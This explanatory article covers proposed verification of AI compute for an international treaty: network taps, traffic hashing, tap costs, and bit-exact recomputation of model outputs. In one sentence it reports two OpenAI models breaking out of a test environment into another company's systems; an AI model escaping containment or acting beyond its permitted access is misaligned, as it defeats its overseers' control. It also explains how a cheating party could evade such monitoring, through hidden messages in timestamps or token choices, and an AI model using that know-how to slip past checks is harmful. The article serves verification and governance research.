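# Network taps and recomputation for verifying AI compute, and why intelligence agencies may doubt them

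## What are network taps and recomputation meant to prove?

Network taps and recomputation are two ways to check what the computers in an AI data centre have been doing. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without stopping it. Recomputation, which some researchers call replay, means rerunning a declared piece of work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Researchers have proposed combining the two so that rival states, usually the United States and China in their examples, could check each other's compliance with an agreement that limits AI. No such agreement exists, and the combined system is still a design.

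### Why watch the chips?

An AI model of the kind such an agreement would cover is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights, as chips process a huge body of text and other data in batches and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch. Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips run a request through the weights and produce an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Both training and inference run on AI chips, which specialise in this kind of arithmetic and exchange data with one another very fast. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling.

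Anyone with access can copy a model's weights or training code without changing the original, but chips are harder to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the reasons why computing power, or "compute", is a better target for inspection than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips take up space and draw power, so outsiders can detect them. A government can withhold a chip from a buyer, but not an idea that has already spread. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies make chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

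Finding the chips does not show what they are used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data. He compared this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, material for a bomb. Satellite pictures of a data centre cannot show which kind of work happens inside, so somebody has to examine the computation itself.

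### Prover, Verifier and commitment

The literature takes two terms from computer security. The Prover runs the chips and must show what they were used for, and the Verifier checks the Prover's statements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, allows the Prover to be either a company or a government. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) plans for the worst case, in which the Prover is a state colluding with all its companies and the Verifier is a rival state that would like to steal the Prover's weights, code and training data. Under a treaty between two AI powers, each would be both Prover and Verifier.

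Shavit describes the Prover as a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. This makes the Verifier's task easier than it sounds, because the Verifier needs to catch the Prover cheating only once.

The Prover could end all argument by opening its files, but the files are exactly what it wants to protect. The way round this is the hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any input into 64 characters. For the word "hello" those characters begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello", with a capital, they begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the 64 characters to the input, or to find a second input that gives the same ones. (A Verifier could of course guess a single word by hashing the whole dictionary, so anyone hashing something that short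 would add a long random number to it first.)

A hash handed over in advance is a commitment. Suppose a data centre sends an answer to a customer on 3 March. A device on the cable hashes the data as it leaves, and the Verifier receives the hash but cannot read the answer. In June the Verifier asks for the data behind the hash. The Prover feeds the stored data into an audit environment, a sealed set of computers inside its own site from which only an agreed verdict leaves. If the Prover has altered one character since March, the new hash will not match the one from March. Harack (2026) similarly explains in *AI Verification* that commitments appeal to states because they identify data securely without revealing any of it, so two governments could check each other and still keep their secrets.

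A matching hash establishes only that these are the data that crossed the cable in March, not which model produced them or whether the treaty allowed that model to run.

### The four things a Verifier needs to know

Baker and colleagues start from the declaration, the Prover's own account of which models, code and data ran on which chips and when. Organisations would also declare which large clusters of chips they own. Adapting a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material, Baker and colleagues then divide the Verifier's job into four goals:

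- **1.A: declared work is accurate.** The Prover states that a cluster trained a certain model on certain data. Did it?
- **1.B: declared work obeys the rules.** A declaration can be honest and still describe a violation. A company might openly list a model that lacks a required approval, or training data that include forbidden biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
- **2.A: declared data centres do no undeclared work.** The Prover might report most of what its chips did and leave out a secret project on the same machines.
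- **2.B: no hidden data centres exist.** The secret project might run in a building that the Verifier has never heard of.

If all four hold, there is nowhere left for a large violation to happen, where "large" means work that would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The framework deliberately excludes smaller jobs, partly to keep inspectors out of ordinary people's computers. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

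The four goals also give a way to judge any proposed system, since a sensible cheat will target whichever goal the Verifier checks worst. If a regime would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres and 20 per cent of those in hidden ones, the cheat would build a hidden data centre and have an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection, however good the equipment in the declared ones.

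Taps and recomputation serve goals 1.A and 2.A. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) say this about their own tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They add that the design supplies raw evidence for 1.B, because checking whether work obeyed the rules requires a reliable record of that work, but that 2.B is outside its scope. Finding hidden data centres requires other means, such as chip records, satellites and intelligence agencies.

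Neither method would be enough alone. A tap produces a record of data that the Prover cannot later rewrite, but the record does not show where the data came from. Recomputation can confirm that a declared model gives a certain answer to a declared request, but it cannot rule out that the chips also did other work. With both methods, the Verifier can pick pieces of the recorded traffic at random and ask the Prover to show that declared work accounts for them. Traffic that no declared work can explain is suspicious.

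For goal 2.A, this test works indirectly when the taps sit only on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Such taps would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, though Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps would not stop it from running. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a parallel design that limits how much hidden data can leave the cluster. The better a permitted computation predicts each outgoing token, the less room remains in the traffic to smuggle out anything else. A secret model that can never leave the data centre is less useful to a cheater, but may still have some value.

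### Two rules and what they would demand

A first example is a rule that developers must declare every training run above a certain size, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Governments already use this measure to decide which models deserve special attention, but enforcement depends on what developers report about themselves, as Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

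A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose that the treaty's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

operations and falls under the rule. If the developer admits to only 30 trillion tokens, the figure drops to 7.2 × 10²⁵ and the run appears to escape. A checker therefore has to know how large the model really was and how much data really went into it, which is goal 1.A. The developer could also report the first 30 trillion tokens truthfully and process the other 20 trillion off the books, either on the same chips (2.A) or at a secret site (2.B). Goal 1.B is almost trivial for this rule: once the Verifier has accurate figures, it only has to compare a number with a threshold.

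The second rule is that developers may deploy only approved models. Cankaya includes a version of it in his list of sample treaty rules. In his version, approval depends on a standard set of safety tests, and models that a company uses only internally need it too. Checking this rule requires knowing which weights produced the data centre's answers. The approving body could hold a commitment to the approved weights. The Verifier would then choose some recorded answers, and the audit environment would run the same requests through the approved weights to see whether the answers matched. A developer that had quietly replaced the model with a more capable version would have trouble passing.

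This rule requires much more checking than the first, because it covers every answer that a data centre gives, while the training rule concerns a small number of very large jobs. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the operations spent on a model or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to enforce it. He wants evidence that can single out each forward pass, meaning each run of an input through the model's weights. His hardest case is a Prover that runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Recomputation would give a perfect match, since the declared model did produce the text. Only an examination of the content, which belongs to goal 1.B, could reveal the violation. Cankaya asks his readers whether he is attempting too much here, and a treaty with more modest rules could need less verification.

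Both rules also assume that what they measure matters. A model can stay under a compute threshold or pass its tests and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing good rules as a separate unsolved problem, which more monitoring equipment would not solve.

### From Shavit's proposal to the 2026 design

Shavit's 2023 paper was an early detailed plan for checking large training runs. It relied on software built into the chips, rather than network taps, to save occasional snapshots of the weights, which inspectors could later match against the developer's training records. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his plan needed.

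Equipment outside the chip avoids that difficulty, and later work moved towards it. According to Cankaya and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart explored in 2024 how external networking equipment could limit the kinds of work a cluster could do. Two reports followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues made network taps one of six largely independent "layers" of verification, alongside security features in chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed purpose-built hardware in data centres that would commit to their traffic, which would be checked later at a site both sides had inspected. They concluded that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computation with what existed in 2025, but probably could within a few years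 if they made a serious effort.

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, turned the idea into a fuller design in 2026. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* he stressed that taps can be fitted to any existing AI data centre. His system overview, dated 23 June, combines the taps with recomputation in an audit environment. It requires the design to use parts already on the market, so that installation would take weeks or months, but nobody has yet met that requirement. He published the overview as a working draft in the hope that specialists would correct it.

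Interest grew a month later, when staff at the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the statement, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and the US government should support an international effort to develop them. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan explains that no developer can credibly slow down on its own, so the companies wanted a neutral way to confirm that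 their rivals were slowing too.

The statement did not endorse taps or any other particular tool, and some who shared its aim thought new equipment was unnecessary. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies, with access to work logs, code and internal messages. These inspectors could start sooner, but they would see most of what taps and hashes are meant to conceal. The commentary argues that this exposure is acceptable because states can already steal much of the information. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises a scenario in which the two countries instead agree to move their chips into licensed data centres, under monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready.

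Researchers from China and the West have since worked together to compare verification methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, finds that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to more limited steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on what they call "super intelligence" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

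## What does a network tap record, and where would it go?

How much a network tap can record depends on the type of cable, the tap's location in the building, and how much data passes through it.

### Fibre, copper and two kinds of tap

Data moves around an AI data centre as light in glass fibre or as electrical signals in copper. Copper is cheaper but works at high speed only over three to five metres, so it connects chips inside a rack, which is a cabinet of servers. Fibre carries almost everything that goes further.

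A passive tap is a splitter in a fibre. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. Perhaps 90 or 95 per cent continues to its destination and the rest goes to a monitor. The splitter uses no electricity and contains no electronics, and Cankaya points out that an inspector could check it with a microscope. Gigamon, which sells network monitoring equipment, explains in a white paper that such a tap has one monitoring output for each direction of traffic, and that these outputs can only send, so nothing can pass back through them into the network.

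An active tap receives the signal, turns it into bits and transmits a new copy. It can therefore release data at regular intervals and overwrite spare fields in the addressing information, which removes two ways a Prover might hide a message. The extra delay hardly matters at the edge of the data centre, since users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token.

However, a broken active tap cuts the connection. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips could earn $100,000 a day, so a failure would be expensive. Niagara Networks, another equipment maker, adds circuitry that keeps traffic flowing when an active tap loses power. That suits a company monitoring its own network, but under a treaty it would let unrecorded data through whenever someone cut the tap's power.

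Nobody can split a copper signal passively. At the newest speeds, the signal degrades so badly along the cable that a tap has to reconstruct it with heavy processing before sending it on. Cankaya considers two ways to tap copper. The maker of the switch chips that route the traffic could add a monitoring output. This would cause no delay, but only that maker can do it. Alternatively, engineers could insert a retimer, a small repeater that cleans up the signal, and persuade its maker to expose a copy of the bits. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per pass, a noticeable delay for chips that exchange results constantly. He expects either option to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

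### One request through the tap

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate a letter. The request crosses the internet in encrypted packets. Each packet has a payload, which is a piece of the message, and headers, which hold the addresses and delivery instructions. A gateway at the data centre removes the encryption. Cankaya and colleagues put the tap directly behind this gateway so that it receives the payloads unencrypted.

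Some data centres encrypt their internal traffic. The tap then hashes the encrypted data, and the Prover keeps the keys so that the audit environment can decrypt it later. This works only if the Prover has the keys, and Nvidia is extending a security feature that hides them even from the machines' operator. However, most leading AI systems did not encrypt their internal links when Cankaya surveyed them in April 2026.

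The chips produce the translation, and it goes back out through the same tap, usually one token at a time. Most of the outgoing data is labels attached to the tokens. In the OpenAI format that Cankaya uses as an example, the single token "Hello" takes up 228 characters because each token is sent with an identification number, a date, the model's name and other details.

The tap does not separate this conversation from the rest of the traffic, which includes other customers' requests, engineers' remote log-ins and files on their way to the chips. It hashes the payloads of one group of packets at a time, so a single hash might cover the end of the translated letter and the beginning of a stranger's question. Cankaya wants the tap to be this simple because a device that only cuts up a stream and hashes the pieces needs no software, which leaves very little for an attacker to exploit.

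The fibre carrying the hashes out is also split, so the Prover receives the same stream as the Verifier and can check that it contains only correct hashes. In the April design, the tap timestamped each hash. Cankaya dropped this in June because the last digits of a very precise timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each side now records when each hash arrives.

The Verifier ends up with a long list of hashes and arrival times. The Prover keeps the plain data for as long as the agreement requires and writes a manifest identifying what each range of hashes represents. For example, hashes 4,000 to 4,060 might represent the answer to a particular request. The Prover could give the Verifier a public version with only broad labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", and reserve a detailed version for the audit environment.

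The manifest lets the Verifier ask for file downloads specifically, rather than name a stretch of time and hope it is long enough to contain some complete files. A dishonest manifest would not help the Prover much, because the audit environment reassembles the challenged data and checks whether the manifest's labels match it.

Deciding which bytes to hash is also difficult. A hash is useful only if the Prover can later produce every byte that was hashed, and computers normally discard packet headers after delivery. Cankaya estimates that keeping the headers would roughly triple the storage needed. Hashing only the payloads avoids this, but the tap then needs circuits that separate payloads from headers.

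### Can the hashing keep up?

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes tests of hashing network traffic on a cable carrying 400 gigabits (400 billion bits) per second. One machine generated the traffic, and a server with a 32-core processor received and hashed it. Two fast algorithms, SipHash and AES-GMAC, kept pace when packets were 1,500 bytes or more. No algorithm kept pace with the smallest packets the standard allows, of which such a cable can carry about 595 million per second. A programmable network card from Nvidia, which would have taken up far less space than a server, managed only about 162 gigabits per second.

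Another weakness of the two fast algorithms is that their security depends on keeping a key secret from attackers. Amodo Design sees an advantage in giving the key only to the Verifier, because the Prover then could not forge a record. However, in Cankaya's design the Prover needs the key to recompute the hashes and check that the tap is not leaking secrets. A Prover with the key might be able to construct false data that matches a recorded hash. BLAKE3, the only algorithm in the traffic tests that needs no key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. Data centres use packets of that size for bulk transfers, but the packets carrying a chatbot's token-by-token replies are much smaller.

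A server beside every cable would also be impractical in a building with more than 10,000 links to watch. Amodo Design therefore expects some schemes to need specialised chips, such as field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture, but it has not yet tested one. Cankaya calculates from published designs that hashing a 400-gigabit link with SHA-3, a standard algorithm that needs no key, and separating its headers from its payloads would take up less than a quarter of an FPGA costing about $4,000. The tests and the calculation make fast hashing look achievable, but the version a treaty would need does not exist yet, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does this kind of hashing.

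### Three places to put a tap

Taps at the **edge of the data centre** record north-south traffic, the data passing between the data centre and the outside world. This consists of customers' requests, the model's answers, engineers' commands, and reports on the machines' state. Cankaya argues that perfect recording at the edge would make all other taps unnecessary, because the Prover has to send its instructions in and get its results out.

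There is surprisingly little to record. Cankaya starts from figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose servers each generate about 14,800 tokens per second. He imagines a unit of 32 servers with eight chips each, in which 26 servers generate answers and six process the incoming prompts. At 250 bytes per token, packaging included, the unit sends out

26 × 14,800 × 250 ≈ 96 million bytes per second,

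or 0.77 gigabits per second. A cheap network card can handle ten. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, the total comes to about 600 gigabits per second. That is a minimum, since it counts only answers to customers, and Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the edge of a real AI data centre.

Edge taps do not record what happens between a request and its answer. Other taps can fill part of this gap by recording east-west traffic, the data passing between machines inside the building.

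The **storage network** connects the chips to the drives that hold training data, model weights and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Taps on it would record which weights the chips loaded, which datasets they read and when they saved a checkpoint. These records would be valuable evidence for enforcing a rule that permits only approved models, because chips normally have to load a model from storage before running it. The taps would not reveal undeclared use of an approved model already in the chips' memory.

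Storage traffic comes in bursts. The connections in Cankaya's 256-chip unit can carry 25.6 terabits (trillion bits) per second but average about 6 per cent of that, so he plans for 3 terabits per second by sharing the hashing equipment among several units. This is still some 4,000 times the traffic at the edge. A full copy of this traffic would need at least as much storage as the data centre contains. The taps would therefore keep only hashes, and the Prover would keep the original data at least until the audit environment had checked it.

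**The links between chips.** Chips that work together on one model constantly exchange intermediate results. During training, these include gradients, which are used to work out how each weight should change. The links that join one 256-chip unit to others can carry about 205 terabits per second, which would be too expensive to store. Cankaya proposes a splitter on every fibre and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recording equipment, so the Prover cannot predict which link will be recorded. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would mean handling about 20 gigabits per second. Because a gradient reflects a whole batch of training data, even one captured piece identifies the computation it came from.

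Hashes work less well here, because the intermediate numbers may differ in their last digits when the audit environment repeats a calculation, and then the hashes do not match. The taps might have to save the sampled numbers instead, which are more confidential than hashes. The Prover would also have to label each transfer with the job, the training step and the part of the model, so that an inspector could tell what to compare it with.

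Much of the data exchanged between chips never travels over fibre. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack with copper, and Cankaya thinks a single rack of its planned 576-chip successor could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. Google's chips pose a similar problem on a larger scale. They work in pods that can exceed 9,000 chips, and the optical links inside a pod carry light in both directions on one fibre, which makes them hard to split. Taps placed only between pods could miss an entire frontier training run inside one pod. Cankaya expects this trend to make edge and storage taps relatively more important.

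### Why inference is easier to tap than training

For inference, the Verifier can draw the boundary around a small group of chips. A few hundred are enough to run a large model, and the heavy traffic between them can stay inside the group. The data that cross the boundary are mostly requests and answers, which take up little space and which the audit environment can interpret.

Training a frontier model can occupy tens or hundreds of such groups at once, which must repeatedly combine their gradients. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of gradients at one byte per weight is a terabyte. Sending it at 0.77 gigabits per second, the rate that carries a unit's answers to its customers, would take almost three hours, and a training run needs many thousands of such updates. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* bases a separate method on this difference between training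 and inference. The method limits how fast small groups of chips can communicate, rather than reading their traffic. In experiments with AI chips, such limits did separate inference from training.

Taps have to handle the full volume of traffic. They could sit at the boundary of the whole training cluster, so that the gradients stay inside. They would then record the instructions and data going in and the finished model coming out, but little of the work in between. The other option is to tap the storage network and the links between units, which brings all the difficulties of sampling. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on later audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

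### What would the taps cost?

Cankaya estimated that edge taps would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, and east-west taps roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. His main example is Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it cost $9.3 billion, including land and utilities, or about $12 million for each unit of 256 chips.

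For the edge, Cankaya multiplies his 600 gigabits per second by 100 to allow for traffic that he does not know about. The resulting 60 terabits would require 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (the parts that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

Without the hundredfold allowance, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough and would cost $11,800. So even if the estimate is badly wrong about the traffic, the taps would still cost almost nothing compared with the chips.

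Tapping east-west traffic costs more. For each unit, the storage taps need $15,000 to $30,000 of FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 of optical parts. Sampling the links between units costs about $25,000, and the optical switch is the largest item. The totals for all 781 units of Colossus 1 are as follows.

| Where the taps go | Traffic per 256-chip unit | Parts for the whole data centre | Share of $9.3 billion |
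|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.77 gigabits per second | $0.9 million | 0.01% |
| Storage network | 3 terabits per second | $27–47 million | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between units | 205 terabits per second, of which 0.01% is recorded | $20 million | 0.2% |

All three together come to between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent. Tapping the links inside each unit would push the cost towards the upper end of Cankaya's range, because many of those links use a type of fibre that does not tolerate splitting, so the owner would have to replace the transceivers. The same applies to some storage networks. An appendix to his April study gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent for storage taps. That figure fits his parts list only if it includes about $40,000 per unit for replacement transceivers.

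These sums cover only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop the Prover from running a cable around the taps. They also exclude the Prover's archive. At 600 gigabits per second, the edge of a fully used Colossus 1 would produce about 6.5 petabytes (6.5 million gigabytes) of plain data a day, although most of that is repetitive packaging that should compress well.

The supply of optical switches could be a tighter limit than their price. Sampling takes one switch for every 256 chips. Cankaya cites estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and would have 100 million by 2027. Sampling would take about 58,600 switches for 15 million chips and 390,600 for 100 million. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023.

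### How much light can a fibre spare?

The low prices for east-west taps hold only if passive splitting works at the speeds of modern links. A splitter divides the signal's power between the live link and the copy, so making the copy strong enough to read weakens the live signal.

Cankaya calculates that live links of single-mode fibre, the type used for longer distances, can tolerate losing 5 or 10 per cent of their light to a tap. Multimode fibre, common on short links, can tolerate losing only 5 per cent, and only if the cable runs directly between the two machines without intermediate connection panels. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that received light varies widely from link to link, so even a permitted loss that a typical link would survive can make the weakest ones fail. A brief interruption on one link can disrupt a training job that depends on thousands of chips.

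A tap that takes less light protects the live link but gives the monitor a fainter copy. A modern link sends tens of billions of light pulses per second, each at one of four brightness levels. At 56 billion pulses per second, a copy with a tenth of the light is close to the faintest that simple laboratory receivers have read. At 112 billion, by Cankaya's figures, the same copy has only 30 to 60 per cent of the light that the best such receiver needs. Amplifiers or more sensitive receivers can make up the difference, at extra cost.

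Corning, the glass and fibre manufacturer, tested its own tap module with three models of 400-gigabit transceiver and measured how much signal was left over. It cautioned that more signal is lost in real buildings, where one extra pair of connectors, for example, adds a loss of 0.25 decibels. For comparison, diverting 10 per cent of the light weakens the live link's signal by about 0.46 decibels, not counting losses from imperfections in the splitter.

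Amodo Design has assessed the different kinds of tap, focusing on how much light the links can spare, how reliable the links remain and how much delay the taps add. According to Cankaya, the firm is still investigating whether passive splitting works under realistic conditions at 53 to 112 billion pulses per second. The result will determine whether taps on the storage network and between chips could be available quickly and at the estimated prices, or the first systems would have to rely on edge taps alone. Edge taps avoid this problem because an active tap sends out a fresh signal at full strength.

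Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written after the July 2026 statement by AI company staff, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The taps were still being designed when the piece was written.

### Taps already in use

Organisations have copied network traffic for legal and security reasons for years. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt that tap its trading network and record a very precise time for each message, under European rules that require such evidence. The exchange is an attractive comparison for a treaty because its traders may have good reason to hide what they did. In the United States, roughly 100 telecommunications providers use a passive probe from the company Subsentio for lawful interception, in which the authorities use legal powers to obtain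 a particular person's communications.

Governments also record their own networks. A White House memorandum required US civilian agencies at the highest of four security levels to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The Office of Management and Budget replaced it in May 2026 with a policy that adjusts the requirements to the risk. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card that the authorities have approved for information classified up to NATO SECRET. The company configures the chip in a secure facility after manufacture, to guard against hidden changes by the factory.

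Cankaya takes these examples as evidence that accurate, high-speed recording is a solved problem, and they support that claim. They don't support his further claim that mutually distrustful parties already operate such systems. The exchange chooses its own taps and trusts them. A telephone company and the police may disagree about a warrant, but they answer to the same courts. An agency that records its own network doesn't have to convince anyone else that the record is accurate. In all of these cases the owner may also read what it records, so nobody has to use the equipment to prove something about data that must stay secret. A treaty tap would sit in one state's building and report to a rival, and each state would suspect the other of tampering with it.

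## How does recomputing a sample of the work expose a false declaration?

To test the Prover's declaration, the Verifier picks some of the recorded hashes at random and the audit environment repeats the work behind them.

### One answer through the audit

Suppose that hashes 4,000 to 4,060 cover a chatbot's translation of a letter, and that the Verifier challenges them three months later. In the system that Cankaya proposes, the audit then runs as follows:

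1. The Verifier sends the challenge into the audit environment over a one-way link.
2. The Prover supplies the stored data, the matching entries in its manifest, and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. The audit computers check the data against the hashes from three months ago and against the manifest.
4. They run the request through the declared model again and compare the result with the recorded answer.
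5. They screen the content for forbidden uses.
6. They compare verdicts with one another, since each side relies on its own computer. If the verdicts agree, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it can consist of the challenged hashes alone.

The audit can fail at several points, and the failures mean different things. If the Prover cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, the Prover fails the audit outright. A broken disk would look the same as deliberate deletion, so an honest Prover has good reason to keep backups.

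A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The Prover may have used another model, or run the right model but logged the wrong software version. The equipment may also be faulty. Cankaya proposes investigating before blaming anyone.

If the audit computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating. One of them could also fail on purpose to leak information, since each failure reveals one bit to the outside world. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

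He leaves the form of an investigation to the negotiators, but warns that audits become much less effective if the Prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every software bug as a violation. Recomputation is therefore much more useful if honest work almost always gives a matching result, but on ordinary AI systems it often does not.

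### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version keeps about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, and the computer rounds anything in between. The order of an addition can then change its result:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

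100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer cannot store −99,999,999 exactly, so it rounds the number to −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost before the last addition.

A forward pass consists largely of very long sums. The chip splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. How it splits them depends on the chip's design, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The letter might share the chips with 40 other requests at a busy hour and with five at night, so the last digits of the results may differ even though the model and the letter are the same.

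Usually nobody would notice a tiny difference. But the model gives every possible next token a score, and when the two highest scores are almost equal, a tiny difference can decide which token the model picks. Every later token then builds on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had it choose the highest-scoring token every time.

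If an auditor accepted small mismatches, a Prover could use them to hide cheating. It could choose among several acceptable tokens to spell out a secret message, or add an undeclared request to a batch and attribute the altered digits to rounding.

### Logging the order of operations

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness is not random. Under the same conditions, the chips add the same numbers in the same order every time. An auditor who knows the conditions can therefore demand a bit-exact match, meaning one that is identical in every binary digit. The Prover has to log:

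- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used to run them;
- how it divided the work among chips, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer;
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the log needs just one extra whole number per pass. If the chips read some prompts while they generate answers to others, the log also has to record which requests were at which stage and how long each one was. These items determine the arithmetic, but to reproduce the choice of tokens, the auditor also needs the sampling settings and the random seed, which is the number a computer starts from when it generates its "random" choices.

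Cankaya tested the idea on rented Nvidia chips with models from five developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek. He used two common programs for running models and modified neither. With the conditions fixed, repeated runs gave results that were identical bit for bit, even on different chips of the same type. The number of other requests in the batch often affected the results, but their content never did.

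The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to low-precision integers. Cankaya traced the problem to a routine that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on factors like memory delays and chip temperature, so no practical log could capture it. When he switched one of the affected models to a different routine, the randomness disappeared. A treaty could require Provers to avoid such routines.

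Bit-exact replay would be awkward if every audit environment needed every type of chip. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In one test on a small model with 4 billion weights, he checked the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, and all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip. The program failed on some very short inputs. With 100 tokens on an H100 chip, 37.9 per cent of the values in one step were wrong because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine. There were no errors with 250 tokens or more.

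The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Most frontier models work this way. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found that it uses no kind of arithmetic his program lacks. He has not tested chips from other makers, though he expects the method to work on them.

An audit is much less precise if the auditor has neither the same chips as the Prover nor an imitation of them. When Cankaya replayed work from one generation of chip on another, he could still identify the compression format the Prover had used, but not the batch size, because the difference between the chips was as large as the effect of batch size. He would probably have missed an undeclared request in a batch.

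Another approach is to make the order of operations irrelevant, and developers can do this by writing routines whose results do not depend on the batch size. Early versions slowed systems by about 20 per cent, according to Cankaya, but DeepSeek reports that its own lose very little speed. In tests reported in *EigenAI* (2026), two H100 machines gave identical results even when the batch size varied by 20 per cent, and the system ran about 2 per cent slower. Results from an A100, the previous generation of chip, never matched those from an H100. Integer arithmetic removes that difference too, since whole numbers give the same total in any order as long as they stay within range. The engine in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) produced identical output on ordinary processors and AI chips.

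Cankaya sees a drawback in routines that round the same way whatever the batch size. The auditor can't use the rounding to tell how many requests the chips were processing, and so loses a way to detect extra ones. He suggests that a treaty might require routines whose rounding depends on whatever the Verifier wants to know.

### Accepting a near match

Karvonen and colleagues designed a method for cases where an exact match is impractical, such as when a company serves the same model on several types of chip. It relies on how many chatbots choose each token, which is to add a random number to every candidate's score and pick the one with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, so if the Prover is honest, only rounding can make the auditor's choice differ from the Prover's.

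The auditor feeds the whole recorded answer through the declared model at once. This is faster than generating it again because the chips don't have to wait for one token before starting on the next. At every position, the auditor compares the recorded token with the model's own pick. If they differ, the auditor measures how far the recorded token's score falls below that of the model's pick. The gap is usually small if the declaration is honest, but a different model will sometimes produce a token that scores far too low for the declared model to have picked it. The auditor then compares the average gap over many tokens with the average from runs known to be honest.

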